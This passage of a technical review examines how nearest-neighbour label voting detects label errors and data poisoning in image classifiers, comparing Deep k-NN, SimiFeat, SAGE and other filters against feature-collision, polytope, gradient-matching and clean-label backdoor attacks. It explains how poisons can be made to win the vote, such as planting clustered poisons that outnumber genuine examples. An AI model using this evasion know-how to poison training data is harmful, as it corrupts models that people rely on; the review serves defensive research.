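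The bound is pessimistic, because the true class can win without getting every vote. With CLIP, only 20% of CIFAR-100 neighbourhoods belonged entirely to one class, yet the ranking version had an F1 of 79% on the human labels.

The encoder also has to suit the classes. A network trained on the correct CIFAR-100 labels raised that F1 to 93%, although a filter is unnecessary when those labels are available. One trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels lowered it to 61%, probably because it had learned little beyond how to distinguish ten classes.

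### Voting in a network trained on the errors

A defender who has no suitable outside encoder can train one on the noisy data itself. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, trained a preliminary network, used its output layer as the embedding, removed the examples whose labels lost the vote among their neighbours, and trained again on the rest. The output layer holds one raw score per class, so it separates the classes being labelled.

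They also proved a guarantee that allows mistakes in any pattern, unlike the binomial calculation. It covers two-class problems, at points where the likelier class has a probability of at least ½ + Δ. There the vote disagrees with a label exactly when the label is not the likelier class, with high probability, if k lies in this range:

$$\frac{A\log n}{\Delta^2}\ \le\ k\ \le\ B\,n\,\min\{S^D,\ \Delta^{D/\alpha}\}.$$

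S is the smallest distance between two mislabelled examples, D is the number of dimensions, n is the number of uncorrupted examples, and α describes how smoothly the class probabilities vary. A and B are constants for a given distribution and confidence level.

The upper limit on k depends partly on how far apart the errors are. Where S<sup>D</sup> is the smaller term, halving the distance between errors divides the limit by 2<sup>D</sup>, or 1,024 in ten dimensions. If two mislabelled examples coincide, S is zero and the guarantee holds for no k. Bahri and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with 100 clean points and a square grid of 100 mislabelled ones. As they moved the grid points closer together, a ten-neighbour vote became less accurate and needed more clean data to compensate.

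In image tests with a small trusted subset, their filter did as well as or better than the other methods when errors were spread over all classes. It did worse on "hard flips", which change labels to one fixed partner class to imitate confusion between similar classes.

Zhu and colleagues object that a network trained on wrong labels may memorise them. It would then place a cat labelled "dog" among the dogs, and the vote would miss the error. In their reproduction, the method scored 56.2% on the human CIFAR-10 labels, against 82.3% for SimiFeat's vote. With CLIP embeddings and a single trained layer on top, it scored 83.0% against 87.4%. The smaller gap is consistent with a single layer memorising much less than a whole network.

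In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision network on noisy CIFAR-10 labels and ran a ten-neighbour vote on its internal features after 2 and 40 passes over the data.

| Labels | Actually wrong | Flagged after 2 passes | Flagged after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, mildest set | 8.3% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| Human, one annotator | 16.5% | 17.6% | 3.1% |
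| Symmetric | 20.3% | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Human, worst set | 39.4% | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| Symmetric | 58.4% | 84.9% | 25.0% |

After two passes, the share flagged is close to the true error rate except in the noisiest sets. The 84.9% is partly due to a stricter rule, which flags an example if most of its neighbours have other labels, even if its own label is still the most common. After 40 passes, the network had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, and the vote missed most of them.

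Memorisation has a weaker effect in some settings. In *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) trained the language model BERT on film reviews with 10% random errors, and the mislabelled reviews often remained more similar to reviews of their true class than to the others. But when Li, Fan and colleagues trained text classifiers with about 40% errors, the vote barely beat guessing. Its average AUC, the chance that a wrong label looks more suspicious than a right one, was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. The higher error rate probably accounts for some of the difference. In any case, a defender who runs the vote on the trained network's internal representations should use an early checkpoint.

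### Recent benchmarks

Some of the most systematic comparisons leave out the neighbour vote. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, excluded it because it relies on outside encoders. They found one consistently strong method among those that use only ordinary training. It averages the model's predicted probabilities over all training passes, then measures how far the probability of the most likely other class exceeds that of the given label.

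In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared SimiFeat with confident learning, their own method SEI and eight others. One of the eight was AUM, which measures how far the given label's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes, averaged over training. They added label errors to three medical image collections at five rates, either at random or following the confusions of a trained classifier.

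SimiFeat had a higher F1 than confident learning in 16 of the 30 settings, so the two are about equal on these data. AUM beat SimiFeat in all 30. When half the skin-lesion labels were randomly wrong, SimiFeat's F1 was 41.6%, lower than the 66.7% it would have got by flagging every image. The researchers suggest that general-purpose encoders may not transfer well to specialised fields such as medicine.

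On data with real errors, the F1 scores were:

| Data | Confident learning | SimiFeat | AUM | SEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 68.9 | 70.3 | 80.3 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 67.6 | 79.2 | 74.5 | 81.4 |

SimiFeat scores close to the best method on everyday photographs but well below the best on X-rays. LEMoN, which compares neighbours of both images and text, scored about the same as SimiFeat on CIFAR-100 and nine points higher on the X-rays. The CIFAR-100 scores for SimiFeat and confident learning are identical to those published in 2022, so they may not come from a new test.

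Nearly every method does poorly on harder data. For *CleanPatrick* (2025), Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues had medical crowd workers check 16,577 photographs of skin conditions, and marked 32% of the diagnoses as clearly wrong. Confident learning had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. SelfClean, introduced in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023), did best, with an AUC of 0.58. It trains an encoder on the data set itself without labels and uses local distances instead of a vote. No method found more than 35 errors among its 100 most suspicious images, while a random choice would find about 32. The reference answers are uncertain, since dermatologists who rechecked a sample agreed with the crowd on only 67% of the label errors.

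Confident learning also did badly on scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a manual review that found 11.8% of 40,000 test labels wrong or doubtful. Confident learning with default settings caught less than a quarter of these. Results also vary on tabular data, so *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) presents a method that learns how much weight to give each detector on each data set.

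A neighbour vote using features from a good external encoder therefore works well on everyday photographs and takes little compute. On specialised images, though, methods that track a model during training have done better.

### Errors that annotators share

The vote fails when annotators make the same mistake on similar examples, as most did when they labelled the sidewinders in the previous section "horned viper". An encoder might place together 1,000 photographs of sled dogs, with 800 labelled "husky" and 200 labelled "malamute". The dogs could all be huskies, with 20% of them mislabelled at random, or all malamutes that annotators mistook for huskies four times out of five. The labels are the same in both cases, so the filter removes the same photographs.

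By the opening calculation, the filter with k = 9 removes about 196 of the photographs labelled "malamute" and 16 of those labelled "husky".

| | If all are huskies | If all are malamutes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong labels removed | 196 | 16 |
| Right labels removed | 16 | 196 |
| Recall | 98% | 2% |
| Precision | 93% | 7% |
| Share wrong afterwards | 0.5% | 99.5% |

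Raising k makes the second case worse, because the local majority becomes more certain to win. The overall error rate would not reveal the problem either, since these 800 errors would be less than 1% of all labels in a collection with 100,000 correctly labelled photographs of other things.

A better encoder does not solve the problem, because even if it separates the breeds perfectly, a mislabelled malamute's neighbours are all malamutes, and most of them are also labelled "husky". An encoder that mixes the breeds adds real huskies to the neighbours, and so more "husky" votes. The same would happen with chatbot replies labelled "harmless" if every reviewer overlooked the same kind of harm.

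Real annotators make errors of this kind. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 35% of the wrong human labels on CIFAR-100 name a closely related class, such as another kind of tree. Their detector, which uses the network's gradients instead of nearest neighbours, found 28% of these errors and 54% of the others. In another set of human labels, 62% of the errors were on images where at least a tenth of annotators had missed the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels. Errors therefore concentrate on hard images, and hard images of the same kind are likely to be neighbours.

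SimiFeat's scores show the same pattern. On CIFAR-100 with CLIP embeddings, the vote had an F1 of 86.9% when 60% of labels were wrong at random, but only 73.5% when 30% were wrong and the mislabelled examples from each class all had the same wrong label. Even the second test is mild, because wrong labels are still a minority in every class.

Finding shared errors requires information from outside the labels, such as a specialist's check of a few photographs from each neighbourhood. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a strategy by Gao and colleagues that uses estimated error rates to correct "totally misled" examples. Suppose a specialist established that annotators often call malamutes huskies but never the reverse. A neighbourhood with 20% "malamute" labels would then have to contain malamutes, and the defender could relabel the photographs instead of deleting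 them. If annotators had called every malamute a husky, the labels would not reveal the mistake.

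## How well does it catch poisons that were not built to evade it?

The binomial formula for honest mistakes assumes that errors fall on examples at random. An attacker chooses which examples to corrupt, which could make the neighbour vote more or less accurate. The attacks in this section were designed only to change what the trained model does, not to evade a neighbour vote.

### Flipped labels

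*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) tested a nearest-neighbour vote against an attacker who can change labels but not content. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and wants a linear classifier to make as many errors as possible. Trying every combination of flips would take too long, so the attack is greedy. It flips one label, retrains, measures the damage on separate data, undoes the flip and tries the next label. After trying them all, it keeps the most damaging flip and repeats the process with the remaining labels. Flipping 20 labels out of 100 this way takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 rounds of training.

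The defence relabels suspicious examples instead of deleting them. If at least a share η of an example's k nearest neighbours have the same label, the example gets that label too. In the main experiment η was 0.5. With two classes, at least half the neighbours always share a label, so every example took its neighbours' majority label.

Paudice and colleagues randomly split each of three data sets ten times, each time using 100 examples for training, 100 for validation and the rest for testing.

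| Data | Examples | Rise in error after 20% flips | Error after flips and relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreastCancer | 569 | 2.8 times | similar to error on clean data |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 6.0 times | very slightly higher |
| Spambase | 4,100 | 4.5 times | similar to error on clean data |

When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels. On the breast cancer data, the best k was larger when more labels were flipped. The threshold η mattered more than k, and raising it left more flipped labels in place.

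The defence is well suited to the attack. A mislabelled example influences a linear classifier most when it is far from the boundary between the classes, so a greedy attacker tends to flip labels there. Those examples lie deep inside their true class, where most neighbours still have the right label and so disagree with the flipped one.

The experiment also favoured the defender, who chose k using a validation set that was as large as the training set and contained only trustworthy examples. A defender with that much trusted data could have trained the classifier on it alone.

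### Why clean-label poisons lose the vote

The clean-label attack in the first section put images labelled "frog" among airplanes, where a label vote can detect them. Peri and colleagues published Deep k-NN at a computer vision workshop in 2020 and tested it on two attacks of this kind.

The feature collision attack starts from a base image x<sub>b</sub>, such as a frog, and a target image x<sub>t</sub>, such as an airplane. It searches for a poison x<sub>p</sub> that minimises

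$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2,$$

where φ(x) stands for the features in the network's second-to-last layer. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the airplane's. The second keeps its pixels close to the frog's, and β sets the balance between them.

The convex polytope attack surrounds the target instead of colliding with it. It adjusts several poisons x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, … until the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

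$$\phi(x_t)\approx\sum_j c_j\,\phi(x_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_j=1.$$

This works because the network's last layer is linear. Suppose the network classifies an image as a frog when w·φ(x) + b is positive. If training makes this score positive for every poison, the target's score is also positive, because it is a weighted average of the poisons' scores. The model then classifies the airplane as a frog, even if no poison matches the airplane exactly.

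In both attacks, the movement that makes the poisons work is also what makes them lose the vote.

### The original results

For feature collision, Peri and colleagues made 16 sets of 50 poisons and added each set to the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. For convex polytope, they made 102 sets of five poisons and used each to fine-tune a network on only 500 images. They set k to the size of a class, which was 5,000 for feature collision and 50 for convex polytope. They counted only poison sets that worked without a defence, so the attack success rate without a filter is 100% by definition.

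| Filter | Collision poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Polytope poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% |
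| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% |

The second filter removes the images whose features lie furthest from the average of their class. The third draws a boundary around each class and removes the images outside it. Neither filter uses neighbours' labels.

Deep k-NN caught almost all the poisons, but most of the images it removed were clean. In the collision test, it removed 0.6% of the clean training images, or about 300 for every 50 poisons, which is a precision of about 14%. In the polytope test, it removed about 21 clean images for every five poisons, a precision of about 19%. This did little harm because the data sets lost so few images. Test accuracy was at least as high with Deep k-NN as with any of the other filters.

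### Choosing k and balancing the classes

In follow-up tests on the polytope attack, Peri and colleagues varied k, the number of neighbours. The five poisons were altered ships and the target was a frog, with 50 images in each class. The defence was almost fully effective at k = 10, twice the number of poisons, and stopped every attack once k passed 50. Accuracy fell slightly when k exceeded twice the class size and sharply when it exceeded four times that size.

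The fall occurs because an image in a class of 50 has only 49 possible neighbours with its own label, so at k = 100 at least 51 votes come from other classes. If those votes are spread across several classes, the image's own label still wins. If one similar class supplies 50 of them, an ordinary image loses by 50 to 49. Peri and colleagues recommend a k of one to two times the class size.

The defence can also fail when the target belongs to a rare class, because there may be too few correctly labelled examples around the poisons to outvote them. When Peri and colleagues cut the number of frogs below about 70% of the size of the other classes, the defence began to fail. They fixed this by copying every example in a small class until it matched the largest class in size, and then running the vote. The defence was then nearly perfect at every level of imbalance they tested.

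Suppose only 10 frogs remain and k = 100, the value they used. A poison has four other poisons nearby, all labelled "ship". If seven of the 45 clean ships are also among its 100 nearest neighbours, "ship" gets 11 votes and "frog" gets 10, so the filter may keep the poison. Including each frog five times gives "frog" 50 votes. There are only 49 other ships and poisons, so "ship" cannot win as long as all the frogs are among the neighbours.

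Copying is safe only when k is large. If the attacker's poisons belong to a small class, the procedure copies them too, and at k = 3 a poison's own copies would vote to keep it.

### A less flattering retest

Han and colleagues retested Deep k-NN in 2026 against feature collision and two stronger attacks, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. Bullseye polytope refines convex polytope by giving all the poisons equal weight, which puts the target near their centre. Gradient matching uses the fact that a network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in a direction called the gradient. The attack alters the poisons until their average gradient points the same way as the gradient from the target with the wrong label. Training on the poisons then has nearly the same effect as training on a mislabelled target.

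Gradient matching does not explicitly move poisons towards the target's features, so there is less reason to expect them among the target's class. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the attack, found that the poisons were distributed much like clean images in feature space. A filter based on outliers did little better than random guessing.

Han and colleagues placed 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, 1% of the training images. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8, 16 or 22 steps on a scale of 255. For the first two attacks they trained only a new final layer on top of a fixed network, a form of transfer learning, and for gradient matching they trained the whole network from scratch. The table gives averages over 20 trials for each setting, with k again equal to the class size.

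| Attack and pixel limit | Success, no defence | Success, Deep k-NN | Poisons found, of 500 | Images removed | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 8 | 15% | 0% | 34 | 221 | 94.6% → 93.9% |
| Feature collision, 16 | 25% | 10% | 85 | 273 | 94.6% → 94.3% |
| Feature collision, 22 | 35% | 10% | 115 | 303 | 94.6% → 94.8% |
| Bullseye polytope, 8 | 100% | 20% | 65 | 252 | 94.6% → 94.7% |
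| Bullseye polytope, 16 | 100% | 0% | 176 | 363 | 94.6% → 93.9% |
| Bullseye polytope, 22 | 95% | 10% | 219 | 406 | 94.6% → 94.8% |
| Gradient matching, 8 | 75% | 10% | 19 | 205 | 94.9% → 89.7% |
| Gradient matching, 16 | 95% | 10% | 39 | 225 | 94.9% → 90.1% |
| Gradient matching, 22 | 100% | 5% | 56 | 242 | 94.9% → 89.9% |

Recall fell from nearly 100% in the original tests to between 4% and 44%. The filter removed between 186 and 188 clean images in every setting, and these may well have been the same unusual photographs each time.

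The pixel limit probably explains much of the lower recall. The original collision attack penalised pixel changes but set no strict limit on them. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) shows one of that attack's poisons, a cat distorted beyond recognition. Under a strict limit, many poisons cannot move far enough to leave their own class, so their neighbours agree with their labels. In all three attacks, the filter found more poisons as the limit rose.

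Surprisingly, the attacks mostly failed even though the filter missed most of the poisons. In one setting, it left 481 of the 500 poisons in place, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it found 78 of 250 bullseye poisons, and the success rate fell from 30% to 20%.

### Is partial removal enough?

A reasonable explanation for these results is that poisons that barely moved are harmless, and the vote removes exactly the ones that moved far enough to affect the model. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) found in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* that many feature collision poisons have no effect on the trained model, and that these ineffective poisons resemble clean images of their own class.

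In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest group of poisons that could make an attack succeed on its own. In transfer learning, that group contained about 90% of the poisons. If the same held in the retest, an attack would need about 450 of its 500 poisons. Removing 65 would leave 435, too few to succeed, which fits the results for bullseye polytope.

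For gradient matching, the smallest group contained about 8% of the 500 poisons, or 40. Removing 19 poisons at random would catch only one or two of them. The explanation therefore works only if the vote is very good at selecting the important poisons, and several pieces of evidence count against that.

With 20 trials, one attack changes the success rate by five percentage points, and even a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. For feature collision at the lowest pixel limit, successes fell from three to none, which would happen about one time in nine if the filter had no effect. On Tiny ImageNet, one of the other filters removed only three of the 250 poisons on average and success rose from 30% to 50%, so a change of 20 points there may be due to chance. The drops for bullseye polytope and gradient matching on CIFAR-10 are much too large to be chance.

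In the gradient matching tests, accuracy fell by about five points after the filter removed roughly 205 of 50,000 images. Losing 0.4% of the data should barely affect accuracy. Every other filter in the comparison also had an accuracy between 88% and 91%, including one that discarded 20,000 images. The most likely explanation is that the defended models were trained differently from the undefended ones, for instance for a shorter time.

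Changes in how a model is trained can stop attacks without removing any poisons. In tests by Yang and colleagues, cutting training from 200 passes over the data to 40 lowered gradient matching's success rate from 45% to 25% and the model's accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues switched to a more common optimiser and added random crops and flips to the training images, success fell from 92% to 51% for feature collision and from 88% to 19% for convex polytope. The success rate of Geiping and colleagues' own attack fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim used random crops and flips that the attacker had not planned for.

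In an independent test, Yang and colleagues ran Deep k-NN on 100 gradient matching data sets, five times as many as Han and colleagues had per setting. Each data set had 500 poisons and a pixel limit of 8, as in the retest. With 40 passes of training, the filter lowered the attack's success rate only from 25% to 21%, and accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.9%. Such a small drop in success is hard to reconcile with the earlier fall from 75% to 10%.

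At the highest pixel limit, Meta-Sift, another filter in the same comparison, removed 59 gradient matching poisons, while Deep k-NN removed 56. Yet the attack still succeeded 60% of the time after Meta-Sift, compared with 5% after Deep k-NN. Perhaps the poisons Deep k-NN removed mattered more to the attack, or perhaps the two filters' models were trained differently. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

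Two controls would help, but Han and colleagues report neither. The first is to train new models on the complete poisoned data set, with exactly the code and settings used for the defended models, and count how often the attack still works. The second is to remove the same number of images at random.

Peri and colleagues tested random removal, which stopped 12.5% of collision attacks and 33.2% of polytope attacks. Removing a random tenth of the data takes out at least one of five poisons about 41% of the time, so the polytope figure could mean that losing one poison often breaks the attack. It could also be partly due to chance variation between training runs. The tests included only poison sets that had already worked once, and Geiping and colleagues warn that the same poisoned data set may work on one run and fail on the next. Some of these attacks would therefore have failed on a second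 run with nothing removed.

Partial removal could plausibly explain the bullseye polytope result, where accuracy stayed almost the same. Yang and colleagues' test is better evidence for gradient matching, and it suggests that Deep k-NN does very little against that attack.

### Too many poisons for the vote

The filter can fail even against bullseye polytope. De Gaspari and colleagues fine-tuned four kinds of network on small data sets with 50 images per class, and let the attacker poison 14% of the data. Of the attacks that worked without a defence, 8% of feature collision attacks, 66% of bullseye attacks and 48% of gradient matching attacks still worked after Deep k-NN filtering. These are averages, and the bullseye rate ranged from 30% to 99% depending on the network.

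Fourteen per cent of 500 images is 70 poisons, more than the 50 images in the target's class. The copying argument above shows that when poisons outnumber the clean images around them, no choice of k guarantees that they will be outvoted. De Gaspari and colleagues found the filter generally effective at lower poison rates.

The paper's own method closely resembles the nearest-neighbour vote. It describes each image by statistics from many layers of a network, averages these for each class, and removes an image if the nearest average belongs to a different class from its label. Each class therefore has one representative, however many examples it contains. On average, about 4% of attacks survived this filter, and accuracy fell by at most about 0.1 percentage points, but the method needs a good network trained in advance.

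### Voting on "poisoned" instead of "frog"

Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, also compares similar images, but the neighbours vote on whether an image is poisoned. An expert first verifies 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones from the suspect data set. SAGE then compares every other image with these 22, without using that image's class label.

The embeddings come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection, to place images of the same class close together. For image i, the score is a weighted average:

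$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

Here s<sub>ij</sub> is the cosine similarity between image i and verified image j, and g<sub>j</sub> is 1 if image j is a poison and 0 if it is clean. A larger τ gives more weight to the most similar images. SAGE removes any image with a score of at least 0.5.

Suppose the attacker altered ships and τ is 13. A suspect ship has a similarity of 0.8 to both confirmed poisons, 0.6 to both clean ships and 0.1 to the other 18 images. The poisons have weights of about 32,860 each, the clean ships 2,440 each and the other images less than 4 each. The score is about 0.93, so SAGE removes the image. If the similarity were 0.6 to the poisons and 0.8 to the clean ships, the score would be 0.07 and SAGE would keep the image.

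Because the weights are exponential, two poisons can outvote twenty clean images. If all the clean images were equally similar to the suspect, the poisons would need a similarity only 0.18 higher to win. That margin depends heavily on τ, which the network learns during training. Han and colleagues report a τ of about 13 in one set of tests, which gives the 0.18 margin, and 3.5 in another with apparently the same settings, which would raise the margin to 0.65.

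SAGE ignores class labels, so poisons that sit close together no longer keep each other from being detected. Once one of them is in the verified set, their closeness makes the others easier to find.

### SAGE against other filters

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Deep k-NN and three other filters. EPIC, the method of Yang and colleagues, works during training. Every few passes, it drops images whose gradients are unlike those of the rest of their class. Confusion Training trains a network on the suspect data mixed with deliberately mislabelled clean images. The network fails to learn most clean images but still fits the poisons, which is how the method identifies them.

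Zeng, Pan and colleagues designed Meta-Sift (*META-SIFT*, 2022) to pick out a small set of images that are almost certainly clean. It searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does badly on the other. Han and colleagues instead discarded the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, so their results provide little evidence of how well Meta-Sift does its intended job.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a pixel limit of 16. Each cell gives feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching in that order.

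| Filter | Attack success | Poisons found, of 500 | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25%, 100%, 95% | | |
| Deep k-NN | 10%, 0%, 10% | 85, 176, 39 | 273, 363, 225 |
| Meta-Sift | 25%, 35%, 40% | 42, 84, 51 | 1,000 each |
| Confusion Training | 5%, 70%, 15% | not reported | not reported |
| EPIC | 0%, 15%, 5% | 454, 481, 60 | 9,190, 9,237, 20,174 |
| SAGE | 0%, 0%, 5% | 497, 496, 480 | 769, 832, 897 |

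In each of the nine CIFAR-10 settings, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons, and no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time. The counts of poisons found are stronger evidence than the success rates because they don't depend on how the final model was trained. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons. The attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but this was a drop from six successful trials to two, which could easily be chance.

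SAGE removed between 1.5% and 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. It therefore lost about 270 to 510 clean images, more than Deep k-NN's 187 but far fewer than the thousands EPIC removed.

Oddly, EPIC removed 40% of the data in the gradient matching test but caught only 60 poisons, when removing the same amount at random would have caught about 200. Yang and colleagues would expect those 60 to include most of the 40 or so that matter to the attack. In their own tests, EPIC cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1% and that of bullseye polytope from 86% to 1%. De Gaspari and colleagues also found that EPIC stopped every attack, but on their small data sets it reduced accuracy from 89% to about 70% at its gentler settings and to below 35% at its strictest.

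### Backdoors

Han and colleagues also tested SAGE on four clean-label backdoors. Each attack added a trigger to 500 training images from the class the attacker wanted the model to choose, without changing their labels. An attack's success rate is the share of 9,000 triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Deep k-NN was not part of this comparison. The other filters included Activation Clustering, which splits each class's images into two groups by their internal features and removes the smaller group, and FLARE, which combines signals from all of a network's layers.

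| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation Clustering | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 81% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 57% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 7% |

FLARE has the lowest figures on the last three attacks, but its models classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary images correctly. SAGE kept accuracy between 93% and 95% and weakened every backdoor, but it removed none of them. A trigger that works on 46% of images still lets the attacker control the model much of the time.

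### Finding the first poisons

SAGE needs confirmed poisons, which are hard to get. If 1% of the images are poisons, a perfect inspector choosing images at random would have to check about 200 on average to find two. The professional annotators mentioned in the first section missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. At that rate an inspector would have to check more than 1,400 images, and would probably flag some clean ones by mistake. A defender is more likely to have confirmed poisons after an attack has been discovered, when investigators can trace the model's behaviour back to its training data. Deep k-NN doesn't need confirmed poisons, so it can run on data that nobody suspects.

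The choice of clean examples also matters. SAGE worked with two poisons when the clean images covered every class evenly. When Han and colleagues chose the clean images at random, SAGE needed about five poisons to find a similar number of the remaining ones. It also removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 in the balanced version of that experiment.

Han and colleagues did not test what happens if the verified clean set contains a poison. Even one can cripple other defences that rely on trusted examples. Zeng and colleagues gave one poison detector 100 trusted images, and it caught 99.95% of poisons. When they replaced one of the 100 with a poison, it caught 3.11%. SAGE could be similarly vulnerable. A poison marked clean would lower the scores of the poisons most like it, and with only two clean images per class, there would be little to correct the mistake.

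## Can poisons be made to agree with their neighbours?

An attacker can defeat the vote by planting so many poisons close together that they outvote the clean examples around them, or by using poisons with correct labels, which match those of their clean neighbours. Several fixes make planted groups easier to remove, but they do little about correctly labelled poisons.

### Winning the vote by numbers

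Suppose an attacker plants m poisons with the same wrong label, so close together that each one's nearest neighbours are the other m − 1. Each poison then has m − 1 votes. If all its remaining neighbours share a different label, they cast k − (m − 1) votes, and the filter removes the poison only if that number is larger:

$$k-(m-1)>m-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k>2(m-1).$$

This is the reason for the advice in the first section to set k above twice the number of poisons. If the opposing votes are split among several labels, k has to be larger. When the most common opposing label gets only half of those votes, the condition becomes k > 3(m − 1).

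This formula also applies to genuine classes, since a class with m members gives each member at most m − 1 votes. Suppose a data set contains 10,000 huskies and 250 malamutes, and the encoder places the malamutes in a tight group surrounded by huskies. The votes would be the same in a data set with the same huskies but, instead of the malamutes, 250 very similar photographs of huskies that an attacker added and labelled "malamute".

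| k | Votes for "malamute" | Votes for "husky" | Result for the group of 250 | Largest group the filter removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | kept | 5 |
| 500 | 249 | 251 | removed | 250 |
| 5,000 | 249 | 4,751 | removed | 2,500 |

No value of k keeps the real malamutes and removes the poisons. With k = 10, the filter keeps both. With k = 5,000, it deletes both, and it would delete any other genuine class of up to 2,500 examples in the same position. With k = 500, it deletes both by two votes, but if the attacker adds one more poison, the vote is tied at 250 each and the filter keeps all 251 poisons.

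Having more classes nearby can let a smaller group survive the filter, but it does not help to tell genuine groups from planted ones. If the 4,751 opposing votes were spread evenly over 20 classes, no class would get more than 238, so a group of 250 would survive whether it was genuine or planted.

Some defences assume that this situation does not arise. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) describe a family of certified defences that work only if the features a model needs appear in more training examples than the attacker can alter. They consider this assumption unrealistic because many useful features appear in only a few examples.

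### When the filter removes the real examples

If poisons outnumber the genuine examples in a small region, the filter deletes the genuine ones. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks that add wrongly labelled examples so that the model fails on one group of similar examples and works normally on everything else.

In one illustration, they trained a simple classifier on data with 20 genuine points in the targeted group and 30 poisons, then applied TRIM, a defence that discards the points a model fits worst. The poisons had already shifted the classifier towards fitting them, so TRIM discarded genuine points and made the damage worse.

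A disagreement filter would remove the genuine points and keep the poisons if the poisons were the majority in a group, just as it keeps wrong labels when most annotators share an error. If 30 poisons and 20 genuine points form a group far from all other data, and k = 49, each point's neighbours are the other 49 points in the group. A poison then has 29 neighbours that share its label and 20 that don't, so the filter keeps it. The filter removes all 20 genuine points, because each has only 19 neighbours that share its label and 30 that don't.

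Jagielski and colleagues also proved a general result about learners that decide each group's label using only the examples in that group. If n examples come from r groups, some attack with at most n/r poisons changes such a learner's answer more than half the time. For 50,000 examples in 200 groups, that is at most 250 poisons. Intuitively, once a group contains as many poisons as genuine examples, the data would look the same if their roles were reversed. The theorem covers k-NN classifiers, which take the same vote as the disagreement filter.

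Their results with neural networks were more mixed. On CIFAR-10, 126 poisons produced an error rate of 74% on one group, while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same. But many groups were harder to attack, and none fell to zero accuracy even with two poisons for every genuine example. *Fragile Giants* (2024) hypothesises that larger models are more vulnerable because they memorise more and so treat each group more separately.

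Finding the poisons does not always repair the damage. On a set of face photographs, Activation Clustering found every poison but also removed a quarter of the training data. Accuracy on the targeted group still fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 22 without the defence.

The theorem applies to automatic methods that use only the training data. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse and carefully checked validation set could reveal an attack, provided it covers the group the attacker chose. In the dog example, it would be enough for an expert to check a few photographs, and the same is true for errors that annotators share.

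### Coordinated poisons and earlier filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, measured how much damage coordinated poisons could do to a linear classifier protected by a filter. They tested five filters separately, each set to discard 5% of every class. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of emails for spam detection, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The attacker knew the clean training data and the test set, among other advantages. Even so, one of the attacks had little effect on images of the digits 1 and 7.

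None of the five filters compared an example's label with its neighbours' labels. The one based on neighbours removed examples that were unusually far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, so the error rates do not show how a label vote would have performed. On Enron, 3% is about 124 poisons, so a vote with k above 246 could have removed them even if they were all in one place, as long as the honest examples around them had the opposite label.

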